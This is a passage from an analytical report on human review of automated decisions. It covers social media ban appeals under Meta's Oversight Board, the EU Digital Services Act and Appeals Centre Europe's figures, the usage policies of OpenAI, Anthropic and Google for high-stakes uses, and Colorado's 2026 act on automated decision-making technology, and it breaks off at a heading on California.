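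The Board responded with principles for social media companies generally. A banned user should learn which rule she broke and what part automation played, and should still be able to see this after losing access. She should be able to give written reasons for her appeal, perhaps by choosing an exception that applies, such as satire or news reporting. The Board wrote that an appeal isn't effective if companies "run the same decision through the same automated process". It accepts a role for AI in appeals but wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation leads directly to a permanent ban.

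It also wants companies to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule. A single total, like Anthropic's, would not meet that standard.

The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta, and Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* called it unclear whether the company would change anything. Denver7, a Colorado television station, reports that months later Meta still described several Board recommendations, presumably from other cases, as "implementing in part" or "assessing feasibility". In one of them, the Board had asked Meta to send appeals to a different reviewer from the one who made the original decision. Meta replied that doing this more widely could mean an "increased operational burden". It did not respond to Denver7's questions.

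### Appeals closed within minutes

Meta told Jasmine Ault that it had permanently disabled her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of photos and contacts. She appealed and says that Meta closed her case minutes later and allowed no further appeal. The company told her that she had broken its rules but not which ones. She paid for faster support and still couldn't reach a person (TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*).

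Lauren Anderson's case, which Denver7 reported, shows what a quick appeal can miss. Meta emailed her to warn that someone had logged into her Facebook account from New York while she was asleep in Denver. Within hours, Meta disabled the account. When she and her husband downloaded her data, they found logins from New York, Texas and London, and signs that somebody had uploaded illegal images during what looked like an identity check. She says Meta rejected her appeal immediately and nobody looked into it.

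Both stories come from the users, and neither is enough to establish how Meta handled the appeal. A rejection within minutes suggests no person studied the case, but it doesn't prove the ban was wrong. If the dispute is whether a picture matches a known illegal image, for example, software can settle it instantly by comparing the hashes again.

Anderson's appeal depended instead on who had uploaded the images. Comparing them again would give the same match, so a reviewer would have to check the login locations, the device and any recent password change. Meta evidently had some of this information, because it had sent her the warning about New York.

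A guilty user could fake a hack by logging in through a server in another city, so strange logins shouldn't automatically restore an account. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that starts a review from evidence that justifies a reversal. By that distinction, logins from three distant cities within a few hours should be enough for a person to review the case. Before restoring the account, the reviewer might also want to see that the images came from a device Anderson had never used.

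Losing an account can do a person a lot of harm. Anderson says she once earned more than $5,000 a month through social media, and Facebook was also where people had followed her recovery from a serious accident. A spammer who opened an account this morning can open another in a few minutes. Giving both of them the same form and two-minute appeal is too little for Anderson, though it may be more than the spammer needs.

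### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge about decisions such as removing a post or closing an account. Users have at least six months to do so. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not fully automate them.

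The article doesn't forbid automatic bans. The potter's site may close her account without anyone looking at it, but if she complains, the site can't use software alone to reject her complaint. Human review therefore comes only after the ban, and only for people who complain.

The protection this gives depends on what supervision involves. If one employee supervises software that closes 5,000 complaints a day, she can no more read each case than Cigna's doctors could. A platform that wants to be safe should have an employee read each complaint and the evidence.

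The person reviewing an appeal also needs information the software didn't have. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could neither explain why they were appealing nor attach evidence, so even a careful reviewer would see much the same file as the software did. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Within four months, Meta must add a text box for users' explanations and let them attach up to three files. Someone whose account was hacked could attach the login records and the warning email.

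Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, asks whether a text box and attachments will be enough, since Meta appears to handle complaints automatically too. Martha Dimitratou's organisation Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play, and she wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Meta's promises cover neither point. The Commission told Ströbele Romero's outlet, netzpolitik.org, that closing the case doesn't mean it found Meta compliant with every rule on reporting content. The Commission has no other open case about Meta's complaint process.

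Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies charge little or nothing, and platforms must engage with them in good faith but needn't follow their decisions. Nine of them now work together in a network, according to *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). Hughes runs one of the nine, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board.

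### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

When a user submits a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, the Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the content. For a ban, this is usually the last post that led to it. Staff then judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026)).

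The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that between October 2025 and September 2026 the Centre received 43,000 disputes and issued more than 16,800 decisions. They fall into three groups.

| Basis of the decision | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Centre reviewed the content | Nearly 5,000 | 74% against the platform |
| The platform supplied no content | About 10,000 | All for the user, by default |
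| The dispute fell outside Article 21 | 1,950 | All for the platform |

Only the nearly 5,000 decisions in the top row are evidence about the quality of moderation. Adding the default decisions would raise the share of decisions against platforms to about 80%, but a default shows only that a platform failed to send a file.

Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Winning one may change nothing for the user, because nobody has examined whether she broke a rule and the platform can ignore the decision. The Centre says it hears every week from frustrated people in this position.

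When the Centre requests a post, some platforms say they can't find it. Others send the text of the user's profile, which is of little use. In October 2025 YouTube said that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (Black Belt News Network). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, but Google, which owns YouTube, still supplied only two of the more than 850 items that the Centre requested over the year (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026)).

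### Why the 74% is not about bans

The Centre also handles the opposite complaint, that a platform left harmful content up, and these cases make up most of the 74%. They include 1,872 posts that users had reported as hate speech and 1,098 they had reported as fraud, according to the Turkish news report *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*. Its headline says that platforms then removed the content, but the Centre's decisions don't oblige them to. The Centre ruled against the platforms in 82% of the hate speech cases and 86% of the fraud cases. These two groups make up about 60% of the decisions on reviewed content. For the remaining 2,000 or so decisions, the rate of rulings against platforms works out at roughly 60%.

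The Centre's earlier report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, has the clearest figures on bans. The Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but had been able to review fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those it reviewed. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone in a protected group, and TikTok said it had carried out the Centre's decision. In another case, the Centre agreed with TikTok that praising someone for throwing a brick into a flat incited violence.

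Platforms supplied the content in less than 3% of the cases, so the 35% cannot be reliably applied to all 5,000 disputes to estimate that about 1,750 suspensions were wrongful. The true share of wrongful suspensions is higher than 35% if platforms sent files mainly where the violation was obvious, and could be higher or lower if they sent whatever was easiest to find.

Cases are also filtered earlier, since a user has to know that the Centre exists and apply within six months. During the period covered by the earlier report, the Centre couldn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which are among the most common complaints in the comments to the Oversight Board, so a European in Anderson's situation couldn't have had a review there. Users can now also let the platform reconsider its decision when the Centre first contacts it. That should help people sooner,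 but it may remove the platform's most obvious mistakes from the cases the Centre reviews.

Some people submit disputes on behalf of others. In the earlier report, three organisations that campaign against hate speech and similar abuse accounted for more than 1,000 of the nearly 3,000 reviewed cases. They look for posts that platforms have missed, so a high overturn rate for harmful content is to be expected.

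The rate rose from 59% in the earlier report to 74% in the later one, though the periods they cover overlap by six months. Part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of cases, since the earlier report included only 45 decisions on fraud that platforms had left up. But the rate for hate speech that platforms had left up also rose, from 70% to 82%. Platforms may have become worse at judging hate speech, or campaigners may have become better at choosing cases.

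Comparisons between platforms also need care. The Centre overturned 93% of the YouTube decisions it reviewed, against 67% for Facebook. It can review a post that is still online by opening the link, without the platform's help. Since Google supplied only two items, nearly all the YouTube cases must have concerned posts that were still online, so a banned YouTube user can infer almost nothing about her own chances from the 93% figure.

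These disputes are also a tiny sample. MyJoyOnline reports that platforms remove hundreds of millions of pieces of content a year in Europe.

### When a ban can't wait

Some abuse does its damage within hours. Suppose a new account sends 2,000 scam messages an hour. If an employee takes six hours to reach the case, the account will have sent 12,000 messages. If software stops the account immediately by mistake, an honest user can't send messages for six hours. That is a small loss for most people, so it is better to stop the account before an employee reviews it, even when the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes.

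The case for blocking automatically is even stronger for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier found the material in 2,018 more. A hash match to a known image is almost certainly right, so waiting for a reviewer before blocking the image would leave it available to others for no benefit.

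Child safety can't justify every automatic ban, though. Even if each of the 15,079 reports led to a separate ban, they would account for only about one in 750 of Anthropic's bans in that half-year. The rest need a different justification. Preventing spam and fraud may well justify many of them, but a service should be able to show, for each rule, how much harm delaying a ban by a day would cause.

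Requiring human review before acting can also harm people, as the journalist's case shows. Threats against her stayed online while nobody at Meta looked at them. A classifier that immediately hid the two posts and sent the account to a person for review would have protected her without leaving the decision on a permanent ban to software.

### Suspending first and reviewing soon

A service can usually stop harm quickly without a permanent ban. It can freeze the account, keep its contents, and have a person decide afterwards whether to close it. If the person finds that the freeze was a mistake, the user gets the account and its contents back and has lost only the time it was frozen.

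The photo-sharing site can use both of its thresholds here. It suspends accounts above the higher one immediately, which affects 7,000 rule-breakers and 999 innocent users. Another 2,000 rule-breakers and 8,991 innocent users fall between the thresholds. For these, the site could hide the flagged post and leave the account open until an employee has looked. Reviewing all 18,990 cases at ten minutes each would take about 3,200 hours, a modest amount of work for a site with 10 million accounts.

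A service may ban millions of accounts for spam, too many to realistically review every ban. It could review all appeals and a random sample of the other bans, giving priority to cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as old accounts, paid accounts and accounts that earn their owner a living. Follower counts alone are a poor guide to that harm, because an account with 200 followers may hold the only copies of a family's photographs.

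Review has to come soon, because a suspension of uncertain length is hard to tell from a ban. The Centre averaged 65 days per decision in its earlier report and has since cut this by two weeks. Someone who earns $5,000 a month from an account, as Anderson once did, would lose nearly $11,000 in 65 days. A service could set a limit, such as three days, for suspensions that rest on a classifier alone, and restore the account if nobody has confirmed the violation by then. It would need an exception for dangers such as credible threats, which an employee should review within hours anyway.

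Banned users also need to be able to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's users find it by logging in with the banned account, and can export or delete their data from the same screen without contacting the company. This works well for most people, but a user whose password has been changed by a hacker needs another way to reach the form, such as proving her identity through the email address she originally registered.

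A service can preserve a banned user's data without returning all of it. Anthropic may restrict what a banned user can export, depending on the violation. Anderson was appalled that Facebook had sent her the data showing the illegal uploads. A service can store such images securely for the police and give the user her own photographs, her messages and the login records she needs for an appeal.

A notice can give the potter enough information to appeal without revealing the service's exact threshold, which spammers could use to stay just below it. For example, "We suspended your account because of a picture uploaded at 3.12 a.m. from a new device in London" would let her reply that she was asleep in Leeds, and a spammer would learn very little from it. If the picture is illegal, the site can describe the rule it broke without showing it again.

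After reversing a ban, the site should also remove the strike and restore the user's followers, sales pages and linked accounts. Meta disabled other accounts belonging to the user who threatened the journalist, which makes sense when one person controls them all. But when the original ban was a mistake, a user can get her Instagram account back while her linked Facebook account stays closed. If a faulty rule caused the ban, the site should find the other users it affected before deleting their data.

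## What OpenAI and Anthropic require of products built on their models

Many lenders, insurers and employers pay to use a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training their own, and they have to follow that company's usage policy. All three policies limit what a product may do by itself in fields such as credit and employment. OpenAI and Anthropic widened their rules in November 2026.

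### OpenAI: from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, replaces "decisions" with "actions". An action can be a decision, a transaction, a submission or any other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests.

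The sensitive areas include education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, migration, critical infrastructure, safety components of products, and national security and law enforcement. The 2025 version listed almost the same areas, but the new list begins with "such as", so other areas can count too.

The old wording fitted a system that decides who gets a loan better than an agent that carries out a step without judging anyone. Suppose a man asks an agent to apply for a visa, and it submits the form with the wrong date of birth. The agent hasn't decided anything about him, but he could be refused the visa because of the mistake. Under the new wording, someone has to review the submission. OpenAI doesn't specify who, so the man can presumably do it himself by reading the form before the agent submits it.

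The rule applies mainly to AI that decides, which now clearly includes an agent that acts without approval. AI that prepares an action complies if the person who approves the action actually reviews it. AI that recommends is mostly outside the rule because a person chooses the outcome, but a ranking of 1,000 job applicants could be a "step" that materially affects the 950 whose files nobody opens. AI that only organises is the hardest to bring under the rule.

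OpenAI describes the change as a clarification. Its guidance for agents gives this some support, because *Using Operator in line with our policies* already told users in July 2026 not to automate actions like stock trading.

### Anthropic's qualified reviewer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has two main requirements for what it calls high-risk AI recommendations. First, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before a company gives it to someone as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change it, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one. Second, the company must clearly tell the person concerned that it used AI, though it needn't name Claude or Anthropic.

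This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026). The table lists its eleven high-risk areas, with some of Anthropic's examples. The last column shows which favourable outcomes a company may automate without a reviewer, where the law allows.

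| Area | Examples | Favourable outcomes exempt from review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on a dispute, preparing documents for her to sign | None |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition, changing a dose | None |
| Finance | Recommending an investment, preparing a tax return | None |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan, producing a credit score for that purpose | None |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim or a prior authorisation | Paying a claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered |
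| Housing | Ranking rental applications, starting an eviction | None |
| Employment | Ranking or rejecting candidates, setting pay, dismissing a worker | None |
| Education and credentials | Admitting students, revoking a professional licence | None |
| Healthcare access | Setting waiting-list priority, ending a treatment | Granting eligibility for a service or programme |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility or the amount of a benefit | Granting or continuing a benefit or service |
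| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of a civil case, deciding an asylum claim | None |

Criminal justice isn't on the list because Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest such decisions at all, even with a reviewer.

The last column covers approve-only automation. A health insurer may let Claude approve all 20 therapy sessions that a doctor has ordered, but a person has to review the decision if Claude proposes only 10, because Anthropic doesn't count a partial approval as wholly favourable. This exception doesn't extend to lenders, landlords or employers, so a bank needs a person to review even the loans that Claude proposes to grant. A loan that the borrower can't afford to repay can harm her as well as the bank.

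Anthropic also exempts writing internal summaries and drafts that aren't the final recommendation, carrying out a decision a person has already made, and applying a fixed rule or formula when the model exercises no judgement about the individual.

### How Anthropic's rules reached internal tools

Anthropic introduced its rules on high-risk uses at least two years ago, in *Updating our Usage Policy*. They addressed organisations that use its models to help make decisions with significant consequences for individuals. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic announced that the requirements applied only when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. The update took effect on 15 September 2025.

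Anthropic's requirements now cover anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. This includes a loan officer who reads Claude's advice to refuse an applicant and then writes the refusal herself. In early 2026, the requirements probably wouldn't have applied to her, because the applicant wouldn't have seen Claude's output.

The duty to disclose has widened in the same way. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) quotes an earlier clause that required disclosure when a company presented outputs "directly to individuals or consumers". The duty now covers anyone who is the subject of a decision based on a high-risk recommendation. This is probably the policy's most important change for people who never see the outputs, such as job applicants and refused borrowers.

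The list of areas has changed less, but it no longer includes journalism. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude* listed journalism among the high-risk uses in the 2025 version.

Anthropic called the 2025 narrowing a clarification, and in 2026 it described its changes as "updates to clarify our requirements for high-risk use cases" (Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026)). It also said that several of the 2026 changes formalise rules it already applied (Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026)). If the rule on internal tools is one of them, a bank that relied on the 2025 announcement would have misunderstood its duties through no fault of its own.

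### Google's rule on harmful decisions

As of August 2026, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on people's rights in high-risk fields unless there is "human supervision". Its examples of such fields are employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare.

The word "detrimental" leaves room in every field, including credit, for automation that can approve but not refuse. "Supervision" is also looser than "review", since a manager who watches the weekly totals arguably supervises a system without examining any individual case.

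In November 2024, Google's published policy contained neither limit and listed automated decisions in such fields among the prohibited uses. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the rewording as adding no new policies and leaving enforcement unchanged. If that is accurate, Google was already allowing some supervised decisions that its old wording appeared to ban.

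### Three loan products under the rules

Suppose a bank is choosing between a tool that summarises loan files, one that drafts refusals for a loan officer to approve, and one that refuses loans by itself. The table gives the most natural reading of how each company's rules apply to each tool.

| Tool | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises loan files | Allowed | Allowed, with no duty to review or disclose | Allowed |
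| Drafts refusals for an officer | Allowed if someone reviews them | Allowed if a qualified officer reviews them and the bank tells the applicant about the AI | Allowed |
| Refuses loans by itself | Barred | Barred | Barred unless a person supervises |

The summarising tool can lose its exemption through one sentence. "Her income fell by 40% in March" is a summary, but "Her income is too unstable for a loan of this size" looks like a creditworthiness assessment, which Anthropic lists under credit. The bank would then need a qualified reviewer and would have to tell the applicant. A summary that omits a pay rise stays exempt because it contains no assessment, even though the omission could lead the officer to refuse the loan. Omissions are the errors reviewers are least likely to notice, as the summaries of care notes showed.

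Anthropic's requirements don't apply to the drafting tool if the officer refuses the loan and then asks Claude to write the letter, because Claude is carrying out a decision a person has already made. They do apply if Claude proposes the refusal and drafts the letter at the same time. The two letters could be identical, so the bank needs a record of who proposed the refusal.

The policies also don't specify how much checking is enough. Anthropic sets no minimum time and doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to open the file. An officer who approves 50 refusals in ten seconds surely isn't reviewing them "meaningfully", but one who spends two minutes on an AI summary and never looks at the bank statements might be. OpenAI doesn't define review, and doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified or have the authority to change the outcome.

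A ranking raises a similar problem. Suppose Claude ranks 1,000 applicants. If the list counts as one recommendation, a recruiter might review it by checking the criteria and reading the top 50 files. If each applicant's place counts as a separate recommendation, she has 1,000 to review. Anthropic doesn't specify which interpretation applies. The second would protect applicants much better but remove most of the reason for using the software.

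The main doubt about how OpenAI's rule applies to the tool that refuses loans by itself is timing, because OpenAI doesn't specify that the review has to happen before the refusal takes effect. A bank that refuses loans automatically could claim to comply if an officer examined every refusal the next morning. Its claim would be much weaker if the officer examined only the refusals people appealed, because nobody would review the others. Anthropic requires the reviewer to act before the company uses the recommendation.

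However, the exemption for fixed rules could allow automatic refusals without human review. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000, and Claude copies an applicant's salary from her payslip and applies the limit. Claude arguably exercises no judgement about her. If she is self-employed and Claude has to work out her income from a year of bank statements, it probably does. An insurer that built a code-matching system like Cigna's PxDx on Claude could also argue that it needed no reviewer, although Anthropic lists medical-necessity determinations as high-risk. The exemption seems too broad for refusals, because a fixed rule can do as much harm as a model's judgement.

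A bank that automated only its approvals would comply with Google's rule but not Anthropic's. It might also break OpenAI's rule, because approvals materially affect people's finances, as denials do, and OpenAI, unlike Google, doesn't limit its rule to harmful effects.

Another OpenAI rule that could affect lenders prohibits evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling, with no exception for human review. Read broadly, the rule would ban much of credit scoring, including SCHUFA's method of grouping similar people. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because it lists credit among the areas where automation is acceptable with human review. But a bank that fed applicants' social media posts into the model would clearly risk breaking the rule, even if an officer read every result.

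The rules can also vary by customer. OpenAI may grant partners case-by-case exceptions, sometimes with written terms. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. So a benefits office could in principle be subject to different rules from a private insurer.

### Monitoring and penalties

OpenAI once checked applications before developers released them. According to the changelog in its 2026 policy, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It has since relied on automated and manual monitoring. Anthropic's Safeguards team also monitors use, and the company can warn a customer or limit, suspend or end that customer's access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and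 human review.

Monitoring of this kind works better for scams or malware, where the text itself often reveals the abuse. A request to draft 400 loan refusals may look the same whether an officer later reads each file or approves all the refusals with one click, because the review happens in the bank's own software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires customers to report how long reviewers spend on each case or how often they change the outcome. If the model companies asked large customers for those figures, along with results from planted cases with known answers, they would have something to check.

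Marks & Clerk point out that a company with a chatbot built on Claude could be held responsible when its users break Anthropic's policy, and advise such companies to check whether their terms of use cover this. The firm also asks how Anthropic will enforce the rules in practice and whether contract terms are a sufficient remedy.

There is little public evidence on whether the companies enforce these rules. Neither company's policy gives the number of customers penalised for automating high-stakes decisions without review. Anthropic publishes ban totals but doesn't break them down by reason. The missing figures could mean that customers comply or that nobody checks.

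### No appeal for the person refused

OpenAI lets account holders appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. A bank that loses access to the model can therefore contest that decision, but a person the bank refuses gets no comparable right. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires businesses that use its models to offer an appeal, give reasons for a refusal or show people the data behind it.

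Anthropic's disclosure rule helps a little, because a refused applicant who knows that the bank used AI may think to ask what the AI got wrong. But the bank doesn't have to tell her which model it used, so she won't know which company to alert if she suspects that nobody reviewed her case. OpenAI's usage policies don't require the bank to tell her that it used AI.

Enforcing these policies might not help an applicant who has already been refused. If OpenAI discovered that a bank had refused 5,000 people without review, it could cut off the bank's access, but neither its policy nor Anthropic's requires the bank to reopen those cases. Both companies could add that requirement, and could make businesses that use their models include a way to appeal in every refusal, without much burden to themselves. For now, an applicant has to rely on the bank's own appeals process or on the law.

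## Legal rights to human review in Colorado, California, the UK and the EU

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado who are refused a job, a flat or a loan partly because of software can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. California, the UK and the EU have related rules, but some apply only when no person was properly involved in the decision.

### Why Colorado replaced its 2024 act

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, but it never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), its most controversial elements included a duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature dropped these and passed a narrower act, SB 26-189, which mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them respond. In the final votes, the Senate passed the act 34 to 1 and the House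 passed it 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

The new act is cheaper for companies, but it relies more on refused applicants to catch mistakes. The 2024 act would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new act, a wrongly refused applicant has to read a notice, suspect a mistake and ask for a review. Few people appeal refusals by health insurers, so many mistakes will probably go unchallenged in Colorado too.

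Ordinary discrimination law still applies. If a decision influenced by software breaks it, the new act assigns the company that used the software and the company that made it their respective shares of the fault. The maker is liable only if the customer used the software in a way the maker intended, advertised or agreed to. In Colorado, this partly settles whether the maker of a hiring tool can be liable alongside employers, which is the question in Mobley's case against Workday.

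### When software "materially influences" a decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Under the act, software materially influences such a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

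The act can therefore apply to AI that recommends, prepares or decides. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that having an employee check every output doesn't exempt a company.

It is hard to tell when a factor is trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposes two possible tests. Suppose a landlord weighs an applicant's references, her payslips and a score from screening software, and the score makes up about a tenth of his decision. The first test treats a factor as trivial only if its effect is trifling or incidental, even when other factors matter more, so the score would probably not be trivial. Under the second test, the score might be trivial because the other evidence played a much larger role.

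Both tests presumed material influence if the decision-maker saw the output, or used it to screen what she saw, and then reached a result consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption under the first test by showing that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgement before she saw the output, and under the second by showing that she had analysed substantial other information, knew the subject well enough and had the authority to decide.

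The first kind of evidence is more convincing, because a score the employee hadn't yet seen can't have influenced her.

The department chose a test closer to California's in its October draft but kept a presumption that companies can rebut, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI* (2026). The department adopted the rules on 19 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), software may materially influence a decision under the rules if the decision-maker reviews its output, the output filters or narrows the information the decision-maker considers, or nobody is meaningfully involved. The firm's example is an employer that ranks several hundred applicants and mostly interviews those with the highest scores. The act can apply to that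 ranking even though a manager makes every hiring decision.

### Decisions the Colorado act leaves out

The act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

As under Anthropic's policy, a summary that contains a judgement can lose this protection. The act's separate exemption for decisions that use summaries doesn't apply if the system produces a score, a recommendation or any "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The August draft defined such an inference as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion.

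Other exclusions depend on the type of decision or organisation. The act excludes content moderation, so it offers little to someone who loses a social media account. Most health insurers and many clinics are exempt from its main duties, except when they act as employers, because a federal health privacy law already covers them. The act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the Department of Law says that it doesn't apply to state and local governments (Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)). The department encourages government benefits offices to comply voluntarily.

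### Adverse outcomes and the 30-day explanation

A company must give notice before it uses covered software to influence a decision. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the application form, is enough.

Stronger duties begin after an adverse outcome, which is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. Materially worse terms than similar people received also count if they are likely to limit access. For example, a landlord may produce an adverse outcome by accepting an applicant but demanding six months' rent in advance when similar tenants pay one month's.

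Within 30 days of the decision, the company must describe it in plain language, explain what part the software played, and tell the person their rights. It must also offer a simple way to get more information, including the software's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. Lenders may use the notices they already send under federal credit law if those notices also meet the state's requirements.

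Colorado's statute doesn't expressly require the company to tell a rejected rental applicant which fact counted against her. Her letter could cite a screening score based on "income, rental history and credit data" without showing that the software had the wrong income. She may have to make a second request, to see her data, before she can find the mistake. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, won a right to a more useful explanation than this.

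Companies may also withhold trade secrets, as long as they tell the applicant they have done so. According to Mondaq's account of the October draft, the company that made the decision remains responsible for these duties even if an outside supplier runs the software. That should spare applicants the trouble OQ had with SCHUFA and her lender, but a landlord can pass on details about the software only if the developer supplies them.

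### Correcting the data

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask how to see and correct the personal data used in the decision. The right covers facts but excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If the software recorded an eviction that never happened, the applicant can have it removed, but she can't demand that her score change from 31 to 70.

This distinction is reasonable, since a score isn't true or false in the way an eviction record is. But the landlord could correct the record and still leave the refusal in place, so she should ask for a correction and a review at the same time.

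### What a reviewer must have and do

The right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration" applies only after the decision and only on request. The statute sets unusually specific requirements for the reviewer, and the table shows what each could mean at a letting company.

| The reviewer must | At a letting company |
|---|---|
| Have authority to approve, change or override the decision | She can offer the flat without asking the person who refused it |
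| Consider relevant primary evidence that is available | She opens the payslips and references, not just the score |
| Have training in how to conduct the review | She has practised on past applications that contain mistakes |
| Not default to the software's output | She can give a reason for refusing that doesn't depend on the score |
| Understand the output's intended use, its limits and the kinds of data behind it | She knows that it handles irregular income badly |
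| Understand the principal factors that produced the output | She can see that low income brought the score down |

Cigna's batch signatures would fail several of these requirements. The requirement to look at primary evidence is probably the most valuable, because a reviewer who reads only the software's summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

The "does not default" requirement is harder to check. The share of refusals that reviewers uphold can't show whether they meet it, but test cases with known answers, mixed in with real ones, could. The act requires companies to keep for three years the records needed to show compliance, but doesn't specifically require such a test.

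The statute sets no deadline for the review. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft rules would have given companies ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. That is too long for most people looking for a flat. The department revised the draft before adopting the rules.

### The "commercially reasonable" limit

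A company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The adopted rules list factors for judging this, including the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on this ground has to justify the refusal with specific evidence (National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026)).

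Suppose a letting company has 5,000 flats and refuses 8,000 applicants a year. If 12% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour for an employee paid $30 an hour, the company spends $14,400 a year on reviews. That is less than $3 per flat, which seems reasonable when not having a review may leave someone without a home.

A large employer could make a better case. If it refused 200,000 job applicants and 12% of them asked for a review, the same half-hour would cost $360,000. But total cost is a poor measure of what is reasonable, because a company whose software wrongly refuses many people will receive more requests and so have a stronger excuse for denying reviews. It is fairer to weigh the cost of each review against the harm a wrong refusal does. An employer could also use short reviews to pick out applications that need a longer one.

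If the company did not bear the burden of proof, it could reject every request just by citing limited resources, and the applicant could not check the claim.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, they generally have to notify the company and give it 60 days to do so. They can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

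The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. The department already has consumer protection staff, but this is a small addition for a law covering employers, landlords and lenders across the state. The attorney general will probably act on patterns of complaints rather than check how most companies' reviewers work.

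Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date they apply. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this statement doesn't bind later enforcement. His complaint about timing has some force, since the department adopted the rules only six weeks before the act takes effect.

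The rules become final 20 days after publication, which follows a formal opinion from the attorney general. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the act in federal court. It has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask for an order blocking the act, though it might not do so. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that, under an existing court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The act can therefore take effect on 1 January while nobody can enforce it.

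### California's opt-out and its human appeal exception

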